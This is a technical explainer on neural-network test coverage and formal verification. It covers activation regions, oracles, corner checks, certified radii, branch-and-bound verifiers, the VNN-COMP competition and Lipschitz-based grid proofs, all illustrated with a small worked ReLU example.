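The two definitions can give different results. A test that is far from all labelled images does not pass under the first definition but is invalid under the second. If a test lies within b of both a 3 and an 8 that the network labels correctly, either answer passes under the first definition, but under the second the network must give the test the same label it gives the nearer image.

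Both definitions compare the network's answer on the test image with its answer on another image, so they check consistency. If the network has mislabelled the original, a nearby test with the same wrong label passes and one with the right label fails. Using only originals that the network classifies correctly avoids this problem.

Closeness also doesn't guarantee that two inputs have the same meaning. Sun, Wu and colleagues collected adversarial examples in which either no pixel changed by more than 0.3 or no more than 100 pixels changed. Changing 100 of an image's 784 pixels could be enough to turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. The network would then be right to change its answer, but the oracle would report a failure. Sun, Wu and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on the best distance measure.

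### Why most regions have no usable test

Even if each of the 784 pixels can change by up to 0.3, which is a generous limit, the neighbourhoods of the labelled images fill only a tiny part of the input space. Each neighbourhood is a box with sides of at most 0.6, so it fills at most 0.6^784 of the space, or about 10^−174. The neighbourhoods of 60,000 labelled images together fill less than one part in 10^169.

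A small neighbourhood can touch many small regions, so its volume doesn't tell us what share of the regions it touches. The largest classifiers enumerated by Drammis and colleagues, with 36,000 training images and over a hundred million regions, allow a rough estimate. If five neurons can switch within each neighbourhood, it touches at most 2^5 = 32 regions, so all the neighbourhoods together touch at most about 1.2 million, or roughly 1%. If ten can switch, the limit rises to 37 million. Most regions would still contain no input that the oracle can judge, even if no two neighbourhoods shared a region.

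The example network shows the same effect if we treat it as a task without a formula. Suppose the only labelled inputs are (0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.8), and b is 0.1. The first input's neighbourhood lies entirely in "both off" and the second's entirely in "both on", so neither triangle contains a valid test. Raising b to 0.3 would make (0.5, 0.2) valid, but a larger b gives us less reason to expect the same label throughout a neighbourhood.

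A tester can determine whether a given region has a valid test. The limit on each pixel's change is linear, so the tester can add it to the region's inequalities and run one linear program per labelled image. If none of these programs has a solution, the region has no valid test. DeepConcolic's record of failed requirements is harder to interpret, because a failure may also mean that time ran out.

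### Other oracles

People can label tests that lie far from any known image if the tests show something recognisable, but at ten seconds per image, a hundred million tests would take about 139 years of full-time work. Guo and colleagues, whose survey covers 89 papers published up to April 2025, also identify the effort of getting correct labels as a central problem. They describe research that tries to reduce this effort by choosing which tests to label first and which to leave out, but for safety coverage, leaving out tests means leaving regions unjudged.

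Another approach, used by DeepXplore, is to compare several networks trained for the same task and treat disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong. This requires no label for the new image, but the networks may all make the same mistake. Disagreement also means little on an image of noise, because there is no right answer.

A tester can also change an image in a way that should not affect the answer. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks a known relation between the outputs for two inputs. DeepRoad, a tool in the survey by Huang and colleagues, uses a generative network to show a road scene in different weather and checks whether a driving system behaves consistently. The new image can differ from the original in almost every pixel and still be easy to judge, an advantage over limiting pixel changes. But the tests reach only the regions that such scenes happen to fall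 in, so the method can't supply a test for a region the tester chooses.

### Inputs that mean nothing to a person

If a region contains only noise, better oracles won't help. A digit classifier has to give every image one of ten labels, and for noise none of them is correct. A tester could require the network to be unsure about such images, but someone would then have to define which images count as noise.

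Test generators outside safety coverage face the same difficulty. In 2023, Riccio and Tonella studied empirically when and why these generators produce invalid inputs. *FuzzInsight* (2026), a paper on the trade-off between efficiency and effectiveness in coverage-guided fuzzing, cites their study. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) argues that researchers should compare generators on how many faults they find, how natural and varied their tests are, and how quickly they produce them.

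A common safeguard is to make the search favour realistic inputs. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* minimises the distance from a legitimate input and adds a "plausibility" filter that keeps only realistic tests. This makes each test more useful but reduces coverage, because the filter rejects every test in a region that contains only noise.

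The tester could remove such regions from the denominator. This would make 100% achievable in principle, but a stricter filter could then raise the score by excluding more regions, without any new tests. It is safer to keep all the regions in the denominator and give a second figure for those with a test that the oracle could judge. For the example network with two labelled inputs and b = 0.1, a suite with one test near each labelled input and one in each triangle reaches all four regions, but the oracle can judge only two of them.

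## What full coverage proves and what it leaves open

Suppose a test suite reaches every activation region and every test passes. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. Every activation region contains a test.
2. The network behaves uniformly within a region, because it computes a single affine formula there.
3. Every test passes.
4. Therefore the network is safe on the whole domain.

The second premise is false. An affine formula can be positive at one end of a region and negative at the other, so one input can meet the requirement while another in the same region breaks it. The example network, which must keep f positive on the whole unit square, is a case in point:

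| Test | Pattern | f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | Both off | 0.3 | Pass |
| (0.55, 0.1) | Only u2 on | 0.2 | Pass |
| (0.3, 0.9) | Only u1 on | 0.5 | Pass |
| (0.6, 0.9) | Both on | 0.6 | Pass |

Region coverage is 100% and every test passes, yet f is zero or negative on 18.4% of the square. The failing area has corners at (0.65, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0.65, 0.35). It covers 49% of the "only u2 on" region and about 33% of the "both on" region. f is lowest at (1, 0), where it equals −0.7.

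A tester who picks one random point in each of the four regions has about a 34% chance (0.51 × 0.67) of passing all four tests and missing this. Three random points per region reduce that chance to 4%, but no finite number of random points reduces it to zero.

Smaller boxes help find failures, but they can still miss very small failing areas. One of the 510 boxes from earlier has x1 between 0.75 and 0.875 and x2 between 0 and 0.125. f is −0.2 or lower throughout that box, so any test in it fails. If the constant in f were 0.999 instead of 0.3, the failing area would shrink to less than a millionth of the square, right next to (1, 0). It would lie entirely inside one of the mixed squares that the 510 boxes leave out, so any suite confined to the boxes would pass.

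Trained networks also have activation regions that contain more than one predicted class. Dingliwal and colleagues took one record for each of the 127 activation patterns that the training data produced in their diabetes network. They used a verifier called Marabou to check whether the network predicts the same class for every input with that pattern. For 53 of the patterns (42%), it does not, so a correct prediction on one record does not establish what the network predicts in the rest of the region. These are not necessarily 53 medical errors, because some of the inputs that get the other class may be combinations of readings that no patient has.

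### Checking the corners

We can fix this by checking the lowest value of f in each region instead of its value at one test point. An affine function on a bounded polytope always reaches its minimum at a corner. From any other point, we can move in a direction in which f falls or stays level until we hit a side, then do the same along that side, and so on until we reach a corner.

| Region | f at the corners | Lowest | Verdict |
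|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.3 at all four | 0.3 | Holds |
| Only u2 on | 0.3 at (0.5, 0), −0.7 at (1, 0), 0.3 at (0.5, 0.5) | −0.7 | Fails |
| Only u1 on | 0.3 at (0, 1), 0.3 at (0.5, 0.5), 0.8 at (0.5, 1) | 0.3 | Holds |
| Both on | 0.3 at (0.5, 0.5), −0.7 at (1, 0), 0.3 at (1, 1), 0.8 at (0.5, 1) | −0.7 | Fails |

The corner (1, 0) appears in two rows, but this can't cause a false alarm because the network's output is continuous, so both formulas give the true output there. If the lowest corner value in a region is positive, the whole region meets the requirement. Otherwise, the corner with that value is an actual failing input.

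Listing a region's corners is practical only when the network has few inputs. The cube of all 784-pixel images has 2^784 corners even before any neuron divides it into regions. A linear program can find the lowest value in a region without listing its corners.

For a classifier, the tester runs the same linear programs as in the search for failing tests, one per rival class. If every minimum margin is positive, the network gives the same label throughout the region. To check robustness around an image, the tester also limits how far each pixel may change, and the result then applies only to the part of the region within those limits.

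This decides each region exactly, but it must run on every region. The largest classifiers that Drammis and colleagues enumerated have a hundred million regions. With ten classes, checking them all would take 900 million linear programs, nine for each region. At half a second each, that would take about 14 years on one machine.

The corner check is verification rather than testing because it uses the weights and biases to reach a conclusion about every input, without using the four tests in the first table. Once every region has passed the check, the coverage score adds nothing to the proof.

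Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, make the same distinction between testing and verification. They note that many applications have essentially infinitely many possible inputs, so experiments alone can't check them all. Their method instead computes the exact set of outputs for a set of inputs. At each layer, it splits the set according to which neurons are on, transforms each piece and passes the pieces to the next layer. The network is safe if the final set of outputs doesn't overlap the unsafe set. For the example network, the outputs range from −0.7 to 0.8 and the unsafe set is everything up to zero, so the two overlap.

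### What a single test can certify

A test can also prove that nearby inputs get the same verdict if the tester measures two distances from the tested input. One is to the border of its activation region, and the other is to the decision boundary, where the requirement starts to fail according to the region's formula. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) prove in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* that the verdict can't change within the smaller distance. If the decision boundary is closer than the border, the distance to it is also the exact distance to the nearest failure.

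Both are distances to flat surfaces, so they are easy to compute. For straight-line distance, we divide the absolute value of a neuron's sum by the length of its gradient. At (0.6, 0.9), u1 is 0.5 and its gradient (1, 1) has length 1.414, so the diagonal is 0.354 away. The sum u2 is 0.1 and its gradient has length 1, so the line x1 = 0.5 is 0.1 away. The formula for f in this region gives 0.6 with a gradient of length 1.414, so the decision boundary is 0.424 away. The certified radius is the smallest of these three distances, 0.1.

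| Test | Distance to border | Distance to decision boundary | Certified radius | True distance to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.3 | None, f is constant | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| (0.55, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| (0.3, 0.9) | 0.141 | 0.354 | 0.141 | 0.636 |
| (0.6, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.424 | 0.1 | 0.424 |

The four certified discs together fill about 32% of the square. In every row, the border limits the disc's radius, and the true distance to the nearest failing input is considerably larger. The decision boundary is the limit instead at (0.625, 0.125), the centre of the largest box in the triangle. The border there is 0.125 away and the decision boundary only 0.025, so the nearest failing input is exactly 0.025 away, at (0.65, 0.125).

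Croce and colleagues found that the regions of normally trained networks are too small for the method to give useful guarantees. They therefore added a penalty to the training whenever a training point lies too close to the border of its region or to the decision boundary. This enlarged the regions around the data. On some data sets, the method could then find the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for up to 99% of test points.

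### Searching outwards from one input

A verifier can certify more than one region around an input by crossing the first region's border and continuing. GeoCert, the algorithm in Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, keeps a list of the borders it has found, sorted by distance from the input. It takes the nearest border and stops if that border is part of the decision boundary. Otherwise, it enters the region on the other side and adds that region's borders to the list.

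Starting from (0.6, 0.9) in the example network, the search runs as follows:

- At distance 0.1 it crosses the line x1 = 0.5 into "only u1 on".
- At 0.354 it crosses the diagonal into "both off".
- At 0.412 it reaches the centre of the square, where "only u2 on" begins.
- At 0.424 it meets the decision boundary and stops.

Every distance GeoCert reaches during its search is a valid lower bound, so a tester who runs out of time still has a guarantee. This is its main advantage over mixed integer programming (MIP), a standard alternative that represents each neuron's state as a 0-or-1 variable and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver.

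Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert and MIP on small networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Both methods are designed to compute the exact straight-line distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. On a network with 40 hidden neurons, GeoCert averaged 22 seconds per image and MIP averaged six. With 70 hidden neurons, GeoCert averaged five seconds and MIP four, so the number of neurons alone doesn't reliably predict the difficulty. On a third network, with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert gave a better lower bound on the distance for every image tested.

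An attack can miss the closest adversarial example. GeoCert, which computes the exact distance to it, found adversarial examples that were on average 31.6% closer to the original input than those from the Carlini-Wagner attack, so a tester who relied on that attack would have overestimated the network's robustness.

*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) gives up some precision for speed. Its method measures the distance to the whole line or hyperplane that contains a border between regions, instead of to the border itself, which requires a simple calculation rather than solving an optimisation problem. The line or hyperplane is never further away than the border, so the search may visit regions it could have skipped, but it never misses one within the chosen radius.

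The drawback is that the method can also return a third verdict, "unknown". For the test point (0.6, 0.9) and a radius of 0.3, it checks two regions and correctly returns "robust". With a radius of 0.42, it also checks the region "only u2 on", where f reaches zero on the line x1 = 0.65. Extended upwards, this line passes within 0.05 of the test point, at (0.65, 0.9). That point is not a failure, because it lies in a different region and f is 0.55 there. However, the method cannot determine whether the part of the line inside the "only u2 on" region comes within 0.42 of the test point, so it returns "unknown", although "robust" would have been correct.

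Fromherz and colleagues tried 100 images per network, with a limit of two minutes each. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, the median time was 0.012 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for GeoCert. Four searches returned "unknown" and one ran out of time. With nine such layers, 37 searches ran out of time, and GeoCert did not finish on 80 images. Yet all 100 searches finished, seven of them as "unknown", on a clothing classifier with 20 layers of 100 neurons that Fromherz and colleagues had trained with the penalty from Croce and colleagues.

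Other kinds of robust training have a similar effect. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) examined networks in which a significant share of the neurons provably never switch between active and inactive within the permitted changes to an image, so a verifier has fewer activation patterns to check.

### Why no method is always fast

According to Jordan and colleagues, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that computing the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example is NP-complete when distance means the largest change in any one input. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding a failing input is hard, but checking one takes only a single run of the network.

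A small construction shows why. Take a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and ask whether some assignment makes every clause true. This is a well-known NP-complete problem. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent it, with inputs between 0 (false) and 1 (true):

- For the clause "a or b or c", the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 0 if all three are false and 1 if at least one is true. For "not b", replace b by 1 − b.
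- For each variable, it computes 2·ReLU(a − 0.5) + 2·ReLU(0.5 − a). This is 1 if a is 0 or 1 and less than 1 in between, which rules out half-true values.

The output is the sum of all these terms. With m clauses and n variables, it cannot exceed m + n, and it reaches m + n only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast method for verifying the safety property "the output stays below m + n" would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

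### How current verifiers work

The construction concerns the worst case. Modern verifiers save work by proving a property for many regions at once, without finding out where one region ends and the next begins. Most use branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the output over the whole set of inputs, allowing for every neuron that might switch.
2. If the bound is above zero, the property holds for the whole set.
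3. Otherwise look for a failing input. If there is none in sight, split the set in two, either by fixing a neuron as on or off or by cutting an input's range, and repeat on each part.

For the example network, ReLU(u1) is at least 0 and ReLU(u2) is at most 0.5 on the unit square, so f is at least 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. This bound is too low to prove safety, so the verifier splits on u2. If u2 is off, f is ReLU(u1) + 0.3, which is at least 0.3 whether u1 is on or off. This one bound therefore proves safety in two regions. If u2 is on, the verifier finds the failing input (1, 0) and stops.

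The most successful of these tools is α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It bounds each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and passes these bounds through the network, mostly on graphics processors. It then adjusts the lines to tighten the final bound as much as possible. It won the annual verification competition in 2025 and 2026 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

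Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 there were 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The collision-warning networks have about 13,000 weights and biases, while the largest network, the photograph classifier VGG16, has 138 million. The tools do not always prove the properties they attempt, and a tool that runs out of time on a problem scores zero.

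The scope of each problem matters as much as the size of the network. The 18 problems for VGG16 have an average time limit of 20 minutes and involve changes to individual photographs, sometimes to a single pixel. The problems for vision transformers, a type of image classifier with a more complicated structure, let each colour value change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The α,β-CROWN team shrank the transformers, which classify only about 60% of test images correctly, to make these problems manageable. A proof for one photograph's neighbourhood is useful, but it covers far less than every region of the input space.

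One entrant, SobolBox, uses a method similar to the argument at the start of this section. It runs the network on a spread of sample points, then uses an optimiser to search for outputs more extreme than those it found. If no output it finds violates the property, it reports that the property holds. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The competition's scoring discourages such guesses, because a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right.

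### What a proof of every region leaves open

Suppose a developer repairs the example network by raising the constant in f from 0.3 to 1.1. The lowest value on the square is then 0.1, at (1, 0). The corner check now proves the requirement in all four regions, but four questions remain open.

Proving a property leaves open whether that property captures safety. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless. In a less extreme case, Fromherz and colleagues proved that a network classifying small colour photographs kept its label stable around 86 of 100 test images, but only 27 of those labels were correct.

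The property may also omit the system around the network. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a network with four hidden neurons computes 1 − |x1| − |x2|. The controter must keep the system inside the diamond where this value is at least zero, and it can push x1 but not x2. The usual safety test checks whether some push can stop the network's output from falling, and inside every activation region one can. But two regions meet at the top of the diamond, (0, 1), and no single push works for both, because the region on the right needs a push to the left and the region on the left needs a push to the right. x2 keeps growing whenever it starts above 0.2, so the system leaves the diamond.

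The corner check above doesn't need to treat borders separately, because f is continuous, so checking each region up to its border covers the border too. A property that involves the slope of f needs a separate check at the borders, because the slope can jump there.

**Does the domain include the inputs the system will receive?** The proof for the repaired network covers only inputs between 0 and 1. If a faulty sensor reports x1 = 1.2 and x2 = 0, the proof doesn't apply, and f is 0.2 − 1.4 + 1.1 = −0.1. In an image classifier, the problem is more often unfamiliar images than values out of range. Ladner and colleagues describe a traffic-sign classifier, a binarised network rather than a ReLU one, that is 96.5% accurate on the German signs it was trained to recognise. On sign types that also exist in Germany, its accuracy is 88.2% for Belgian signs and 81.5% for Chinese ones. The robustness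 problems in the competition use only German images, so solving all of them would not prove anything about how the classifier handles Chinese signs.

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a program may not compute what the proof assumes. For example, suppose a neuron subtracts the sum of three inputs from 0.6, and the inputs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The exact result is zero, which counts as on. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding the inputs from left to right gives about −10^−16, so the neuron is off. Adding the last two first gives zero, so it is on. The activation pattern can therefore depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers.

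Such a switch barely changes the output, because the network is continuous, but it matters when the proven margin is very small. The repaired network stays at least 0.1 above zero, which is far more than the rounding error in so small a calculation. A developer can protect other networks in the same way by proving that the output exceeds a small positive threshold, instead of zero, that is larger than the rounding error the network can accumulate.

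The competition's organisers had to deal with rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If its output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't count the counterexample as evidence against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle borderline cases, because their reference program also rounds. The developers of PyRAT, one of the leading tools, claim that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

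Retraining changes a network's weights, so a proof about the original network does not apply to the retrained one. If retraining changes the output weight of u2 in the repaired network from −2 to −2.3, the four regions do not move and the four tests still pass, but f at (1, 0) falls to −0.05. If retraining instead changes the first layer so that u2 = x1 − 0.25, the regions move. Both neurons are then on at the test (0.3, 0.9), the region where only u1 is on has no test, and coverage drops to 75%. A developer who retrains a network has to measure coverage again and repeat the proof.

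### What full coverage does establish

Sun and colleagues say that high coverage can increase users' confidence, but that how far coverage ensures correct behaviour is arguable. They don't claim that full coverage proves a program correct.

A test suite that reaches every activation region exercises every activation pattern that can occur. If the oracle is correct, the suite also exposes any fault that fills an entire region. For example, if the constant in f were −0.1, f would be negative throughout "both off", and any test there would fail. But f would also be negative in much of the rest of the square, so a single random test would have an 84% chance of finding the fault anyway. The guarantee matters more when a region is so small that random tests would almost certainly miss it. Likewise, a suite that covers boxes instead of regions exposes any fault that fills a whole box, given a correct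 oracle.

Tests also have an advantage over proofs because they run the actual program, including its rounding and programming errors. Suppose a programmer copies the output weight of u2 as −20 instead of −2. A proof based on the correct weights would not detect this. The error has no effect while u2 is off, but full region coverage guarantees a test with u2 on, and at (0.55, 0.1) the output drops from 0.2 to −0.7. If the programmer copies the weight as −4, the output there is 0.1, so all four tests still pass if the oracle checks only the sign of f. Comparing the output with the expected 0.2 would catch the error.

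## When a finite set of tests does settle safety

A passing test shows that the output is right at one input. If the tester also knows how fast the output can change, the test also bounds the output at nearby inputs. One test shows that a whole box is safe if its margin is larger than the most the output can change between the tested input and any other input in the box. In the example network, where f must stay positive, the margin is the value of f at the tested input.

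The Lipschitz constant limits how much f can change per unit of distance between inputs. If distance means the largest change in either input, the example network's constant is 2. In the region where only u2 is on, f falls by 2 for each unit that x1 rises. With both neurons on, f falls equally fast if x1 rises and x2 falls by the same amount. No region is steeper, and along a straight path through several regions, f can't change faster than it does in the steepest of them, so the constant holds for the whole unit square.

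A test therefore guarantees a positive output at every input less than f/2 away from it. The table applies this to the four tests from the previous section, which reached every activation region of the original network but missed its failures. In the repaired network, the constant is 1.1 instead of 0.3.

| Test | f, original | Distance settled | f, repaired | Distance settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
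| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| (0.55, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| (0.6, 0.9) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Each distance defines a square around its test. For the repaired network, these squares cover the whole unit square, so the four tests prove that f is positive there. For the original network, the squares leave large gaps, one of which contains the failures near (1, 0).

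A single test at the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), is enough for the repaired network. f is 1.1 there, and no input is more than 0.5 away, so f is at least 1.1 − 2·0.5 = 0.1 everywhere. This proves the requirement with only 25% region coverage, because the argument does not depend on activation regions.

### A grid fixed in advance

A tester can also place the tests on a regular grid with spacing τ. Every input is then within τ/2 of the nearest grid point in each dimension, so f differs between the two by at most 2·τ/2 = τ. The lowest value of f in the repaired network is 0.1, so any spacing below 0.1 works, wherever the grid points fall. Twelve equally spaced values from 0 to 1 are 0.091 apart, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 tests. The test with the least margin is (1, 0), where f is 0.1 and can change by at most 0.091.

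In general, the grid spacing must be less than twice the lowest margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. If a network meets its requirement with some margin everywhere, a fine enough grid will prove it. If the requirement were only that f must not be negative, and f were exactly zero somewhere, no spacing would be small enough.

The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Twelve values for each of 784 pixels give 12^784 images, or about 10^846. Halving the margin requires halving the spacing, which multiplies the number of tests by about four with two inputs and about 10^236 with 784.

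### The grid theorems of Wicker and colleagues

Wicker and colleagues tried to give their search for adversarial examples a guarantee of this kind. Their argument has three steps:

- Theorem 2: a completed search finds the nearest adversarial example among the grid images.
- Theorem 3: suppose that whenever a grid image has the right label, so does every image within τ/2 of it. If no grid image within distance d of the original is adversarial, then no other image within d is adversarial either.
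- Theorem 4: the condition in Theorem 3 holds if τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ.

Here ħ is the Lipschitz constant of the network's confidence in a class, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute changes in all input coordinates. The minimum confidence gap, ℓ, is the smallest difference in confidence in the first input's class between any two inputs with different labels. Confidence changes by at most ħ per unit of distance, so two inputs with different labels must be at least ℓ/ħ apart, which is at least τ/2.

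But ℓ is zero for any continuous network with a decision boundary. In the original example network, if the sign of f decides the label, the boundary crosses the line x2 = 0.1 at x1 = 0.65. On that line, f is 0.02 at x1 = 0.64 and −0.02 at x1 = 0.66, a gap of 0.04. Between x1 = 0.649 and x1 = 0.651 the gap is 0.004, and it shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach the boundary. Theorem 4 then requires τ ≤ 0, which leaves no usable grid.

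Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test data. This usually gives a positive number, because a finite data set rarely has two images next to the boundary, but the theorem requires the minimum over all inputs. Suppose the data consist of (0.5, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1), where f is 0.3 and −0.3. The estimate of ℓ is 0.6. The Lipschitz constant is also 2 for this distance, so the formula allows a spacing of 0.6. A grid that starts at (0, 0) has four points in the unit square: (0, 0), (0.6, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6). All four pass, although there are failures near (1, 0).

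The other error is in the proof of Theorem 3, which uses the claim that every image lies within τ/2 of some grid image. This is false for the sum-of-changes distance when there are two or more inputs. The centre of a grid square differs from each corner by τ/2 in both inputs, so its distance from each corner is τ, twice the claimed maximum.

With two inputs, the points within τ/2 of a grid point form a diamond, and the diamonds cover only half the area. With n inputs, such regions cover 1/n! of the space, which is 17% for three inputs and less than one part in three million for ten. The condition in Theorem 3 would still hold for a network that fails only in the gaps.

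Wicker and colleagues allow other distances as long as the neighbourhoods cover the space. Measuring distance by the largest change in any one input works, because each neighbourhood is then a cube of side τ and the cubes fit together exactly. But the tester must then use the Lipschitz constant for that distance, which can be much larger. For example, the sum of 784 pixel values has a Lipschitz constant of 1 when distance is the sum of the changes, and 784 when it is the largest change.

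### A margin at every grid point

In the same year, Wu, Wicker and colleagues corrected both problems in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018). They replaced ℓ with the margin at each grid point, which the tester can read off when running the test. A small margin near a decision boundary then affects only nearby grid points, instead of reducing a single number for the whole input space to zero.

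They also use a larger radius, ½·d(k, τ), where

d(k, τ) = (n·τ^k)^(1/k)

is the length of the diagonal of a grid cell with n inputs. The number k selects the distance: k = 1 is the sum of the changes, k = 2 is straight-line distance, and as k goes to infinity we get the largest single change. The table shows the radius for a spacing of 0.1.

| Distance | Radius with 2 inputs | Radius with 784 inputs |
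|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | 0.1 | 39.2 |
| Straight line | 0.071 | 1.4 |
| Largest change | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The margin can shrink from both sides, because the chosen class's score may fall while a rival's rises. Wu and colleagues therefore give each class its own Lipschitz constant and add the constant of the chosen class to the largest constant among its rivals. If the sum is S, the condition at each grid point is

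margin ≥ S·½·d(k, τ)

This is the condition for one test to settle its box, applied to a classifier. The scores here are confidences between 0 and 1, so the margin is at most 1 and a single test cannot settle a distance greater than 1/S.

The grid also needs some points just outside the neighbourhood. Suppose a single input may change by up to 0.35 and the grid spacing is 0.2. The last grid point inside the neighbourhood is 0.2 from the original input, so the edge is 0.15 beyond it, but each grid point covers a radius of only 0.1. Adding the next grid point, at 0.4, closes the gap.

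From the condition, Wu and colleagues derive an error bound. Let F be the distance from the original image to the nearest adversarial grid image, and M the distance to the nearest adversarial example of any kind. If every grid point in the neighbourhood meets the condition, then

F − ½·d(k, τ) ≤ M ≤ F

For a 784-pixel image with a spacing of 0.01, the straight-line error is at most 0.14. If F were 2, M would be between 1.86 and 2.

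However, the condition is so strict that it practically rules out the case in which this bound would be useful. If the neighbourhood contains an adversarial grid image, then somewhere two neighbouring grid points have different labels. These points are τ apart, so their margins add up to at most S·τ. The condition requires a margin of at least S·½·d(k, τ) at each point, and d(k, τ) is at least τ. Both points can therefore meet the condition only if d(k, τ) equals τ and their margins are equal.

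On the line x2 = 0.1 in the original example network, a grid spacing of 0.1 requires a margin of 2·0.05 = 0.1. If the grid has points at x1 = 0.62 and x1 = 0.72, their margins are 0.06 and 0.14, so the margin at x1 = 0.62 is too small.

The condition can still prove that a smaller neighbourhood is safe. A tester can work outwards from the image and stop where the margins become too small. The distance reached is a lower limit on the safe distance, and any adversarial example found further out gives an upper limit. The gap between the two limits may be much larger than ½·d(k, τ).

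Wu and colleagues try to narrow this gap with two searches. A version of the tree search described earlier lowers the upper limit, and a second search, which uses the margins to estimate how far away a failure must be, raises the lower limit. For one handwritten 4, they report a straight-line lower limit of 0.012 and an upper limit of 2.84 after a few rounds. A distance of 0.012 corresponds to changing one pixel by about three of its 255 brightness steps. Each round of the second search took minutes at first and could take hours as the search tree grew. They also prove that computing an exact answer on the grid takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

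### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The tester needs an upper bound on how fast the output can change, so measuring pairs of inputs is not enough. In the concolic testing experiment described earlier, a million random pairs gave less than a third of the ratio that a directed search found, so a grid based on those pairs would be at least three times too coarse. In the example network, pairs from the "both off" region would give an estimate of zero, and a single passing test would then appear to prove the network safe for every input.

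The tester can compute a safe upper bound from the weights. A ReLU never increases the difference between two sums, so the tester can bound each layer separately and multiply the results. In the example network, changing both inputs by one unit changes u1 by at most 2 and u2 by at most 1. The output weights, 1 and −2, can multiply the larger of these changes by at most 1 + 2 = 3, so the bound is 2 × 3 = 6, three times the true constant. Bounding the two neurons separately gives 1·2 + 2·1 = 4, which is still too high because the neurons' effects partly cancel.

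The table shows how many more tests the repaired network needs when the bound is loose, if the unit square is divided into equal smaller squares with a test at the centre of each.

| Method | Bound | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest activation region | 2 | 1 |
| Sum over hidden neurons | 4 | 11 × 11 = 121 |
| Product over layers | 6 | 21 × 21 = 441 |

The tester can use fewer tests by splitting only the squares that a test fails to settle. With a bound of 4, the tester starts with the whole square and cuts each unsettled square into quarters. This takes 17 tests instead of 121, because only the squares nearest (1, 0) need further splitting.

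For a regular grid whose spacing follows the rule above, a bound three times too high multiplies the number of tests by roughly 3^n, where n is the number of inputs. The factor is 243 for five inputs and about 10^374 for 784. Wu and colleagues name FastLip, CROWN and DeepGO as tools for estimating the constant, but warn that verification remains difficult even when the constant is known.

The best bound for a small box depends on which neurons can be on inside it. If no neuron switches inside the box, the formula for f gives the exact change. For example, in the box with x1 between 0.75 and 0.875 and x2 between 0 and 0.125, the repaired network computes f = 2.1 − 2·x1. At the centre, f is 0.475. Since x1 can differ from its central value by at most 0.0625, f can fall by at most 0.125, so its lowest value in the box is exactly 0.35.

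A safety coverage suite can therefore become a proof if the tester puts each test at the centre of its box and records the coefficients of f there. For the repaired network, this settles all 510 boxes from the earlier section. Neurons switch in the remaining 256 squares, so those need one test each and the overall constant of 2. Each square is 1/256 wide, so f changes by at most 0.004 between the centre and the edge. The complete proof takes 766 tests, far more than necessary.

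### Trying every possible input

If the inputs can take only a few values, a tester can run the network on all of them without knowing its weights or a Lipschitz constant. When x1 and x2 vary only in steps of 0.1, testing all 121 inputs finds 26 failures in the original example network and none in the repaired one.

Most sensors give much finer readings, but a designer can round the inputs before they reach the network, so that it receives only values from a fixed list. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) uses this rounding, called quantisation, to verify networks with few inputs. These values need not be evenly spaced. For distance, the paper uses an uneven set from source code by Julian and Kochenderfer, who have worked on aircraft collision avoidance.

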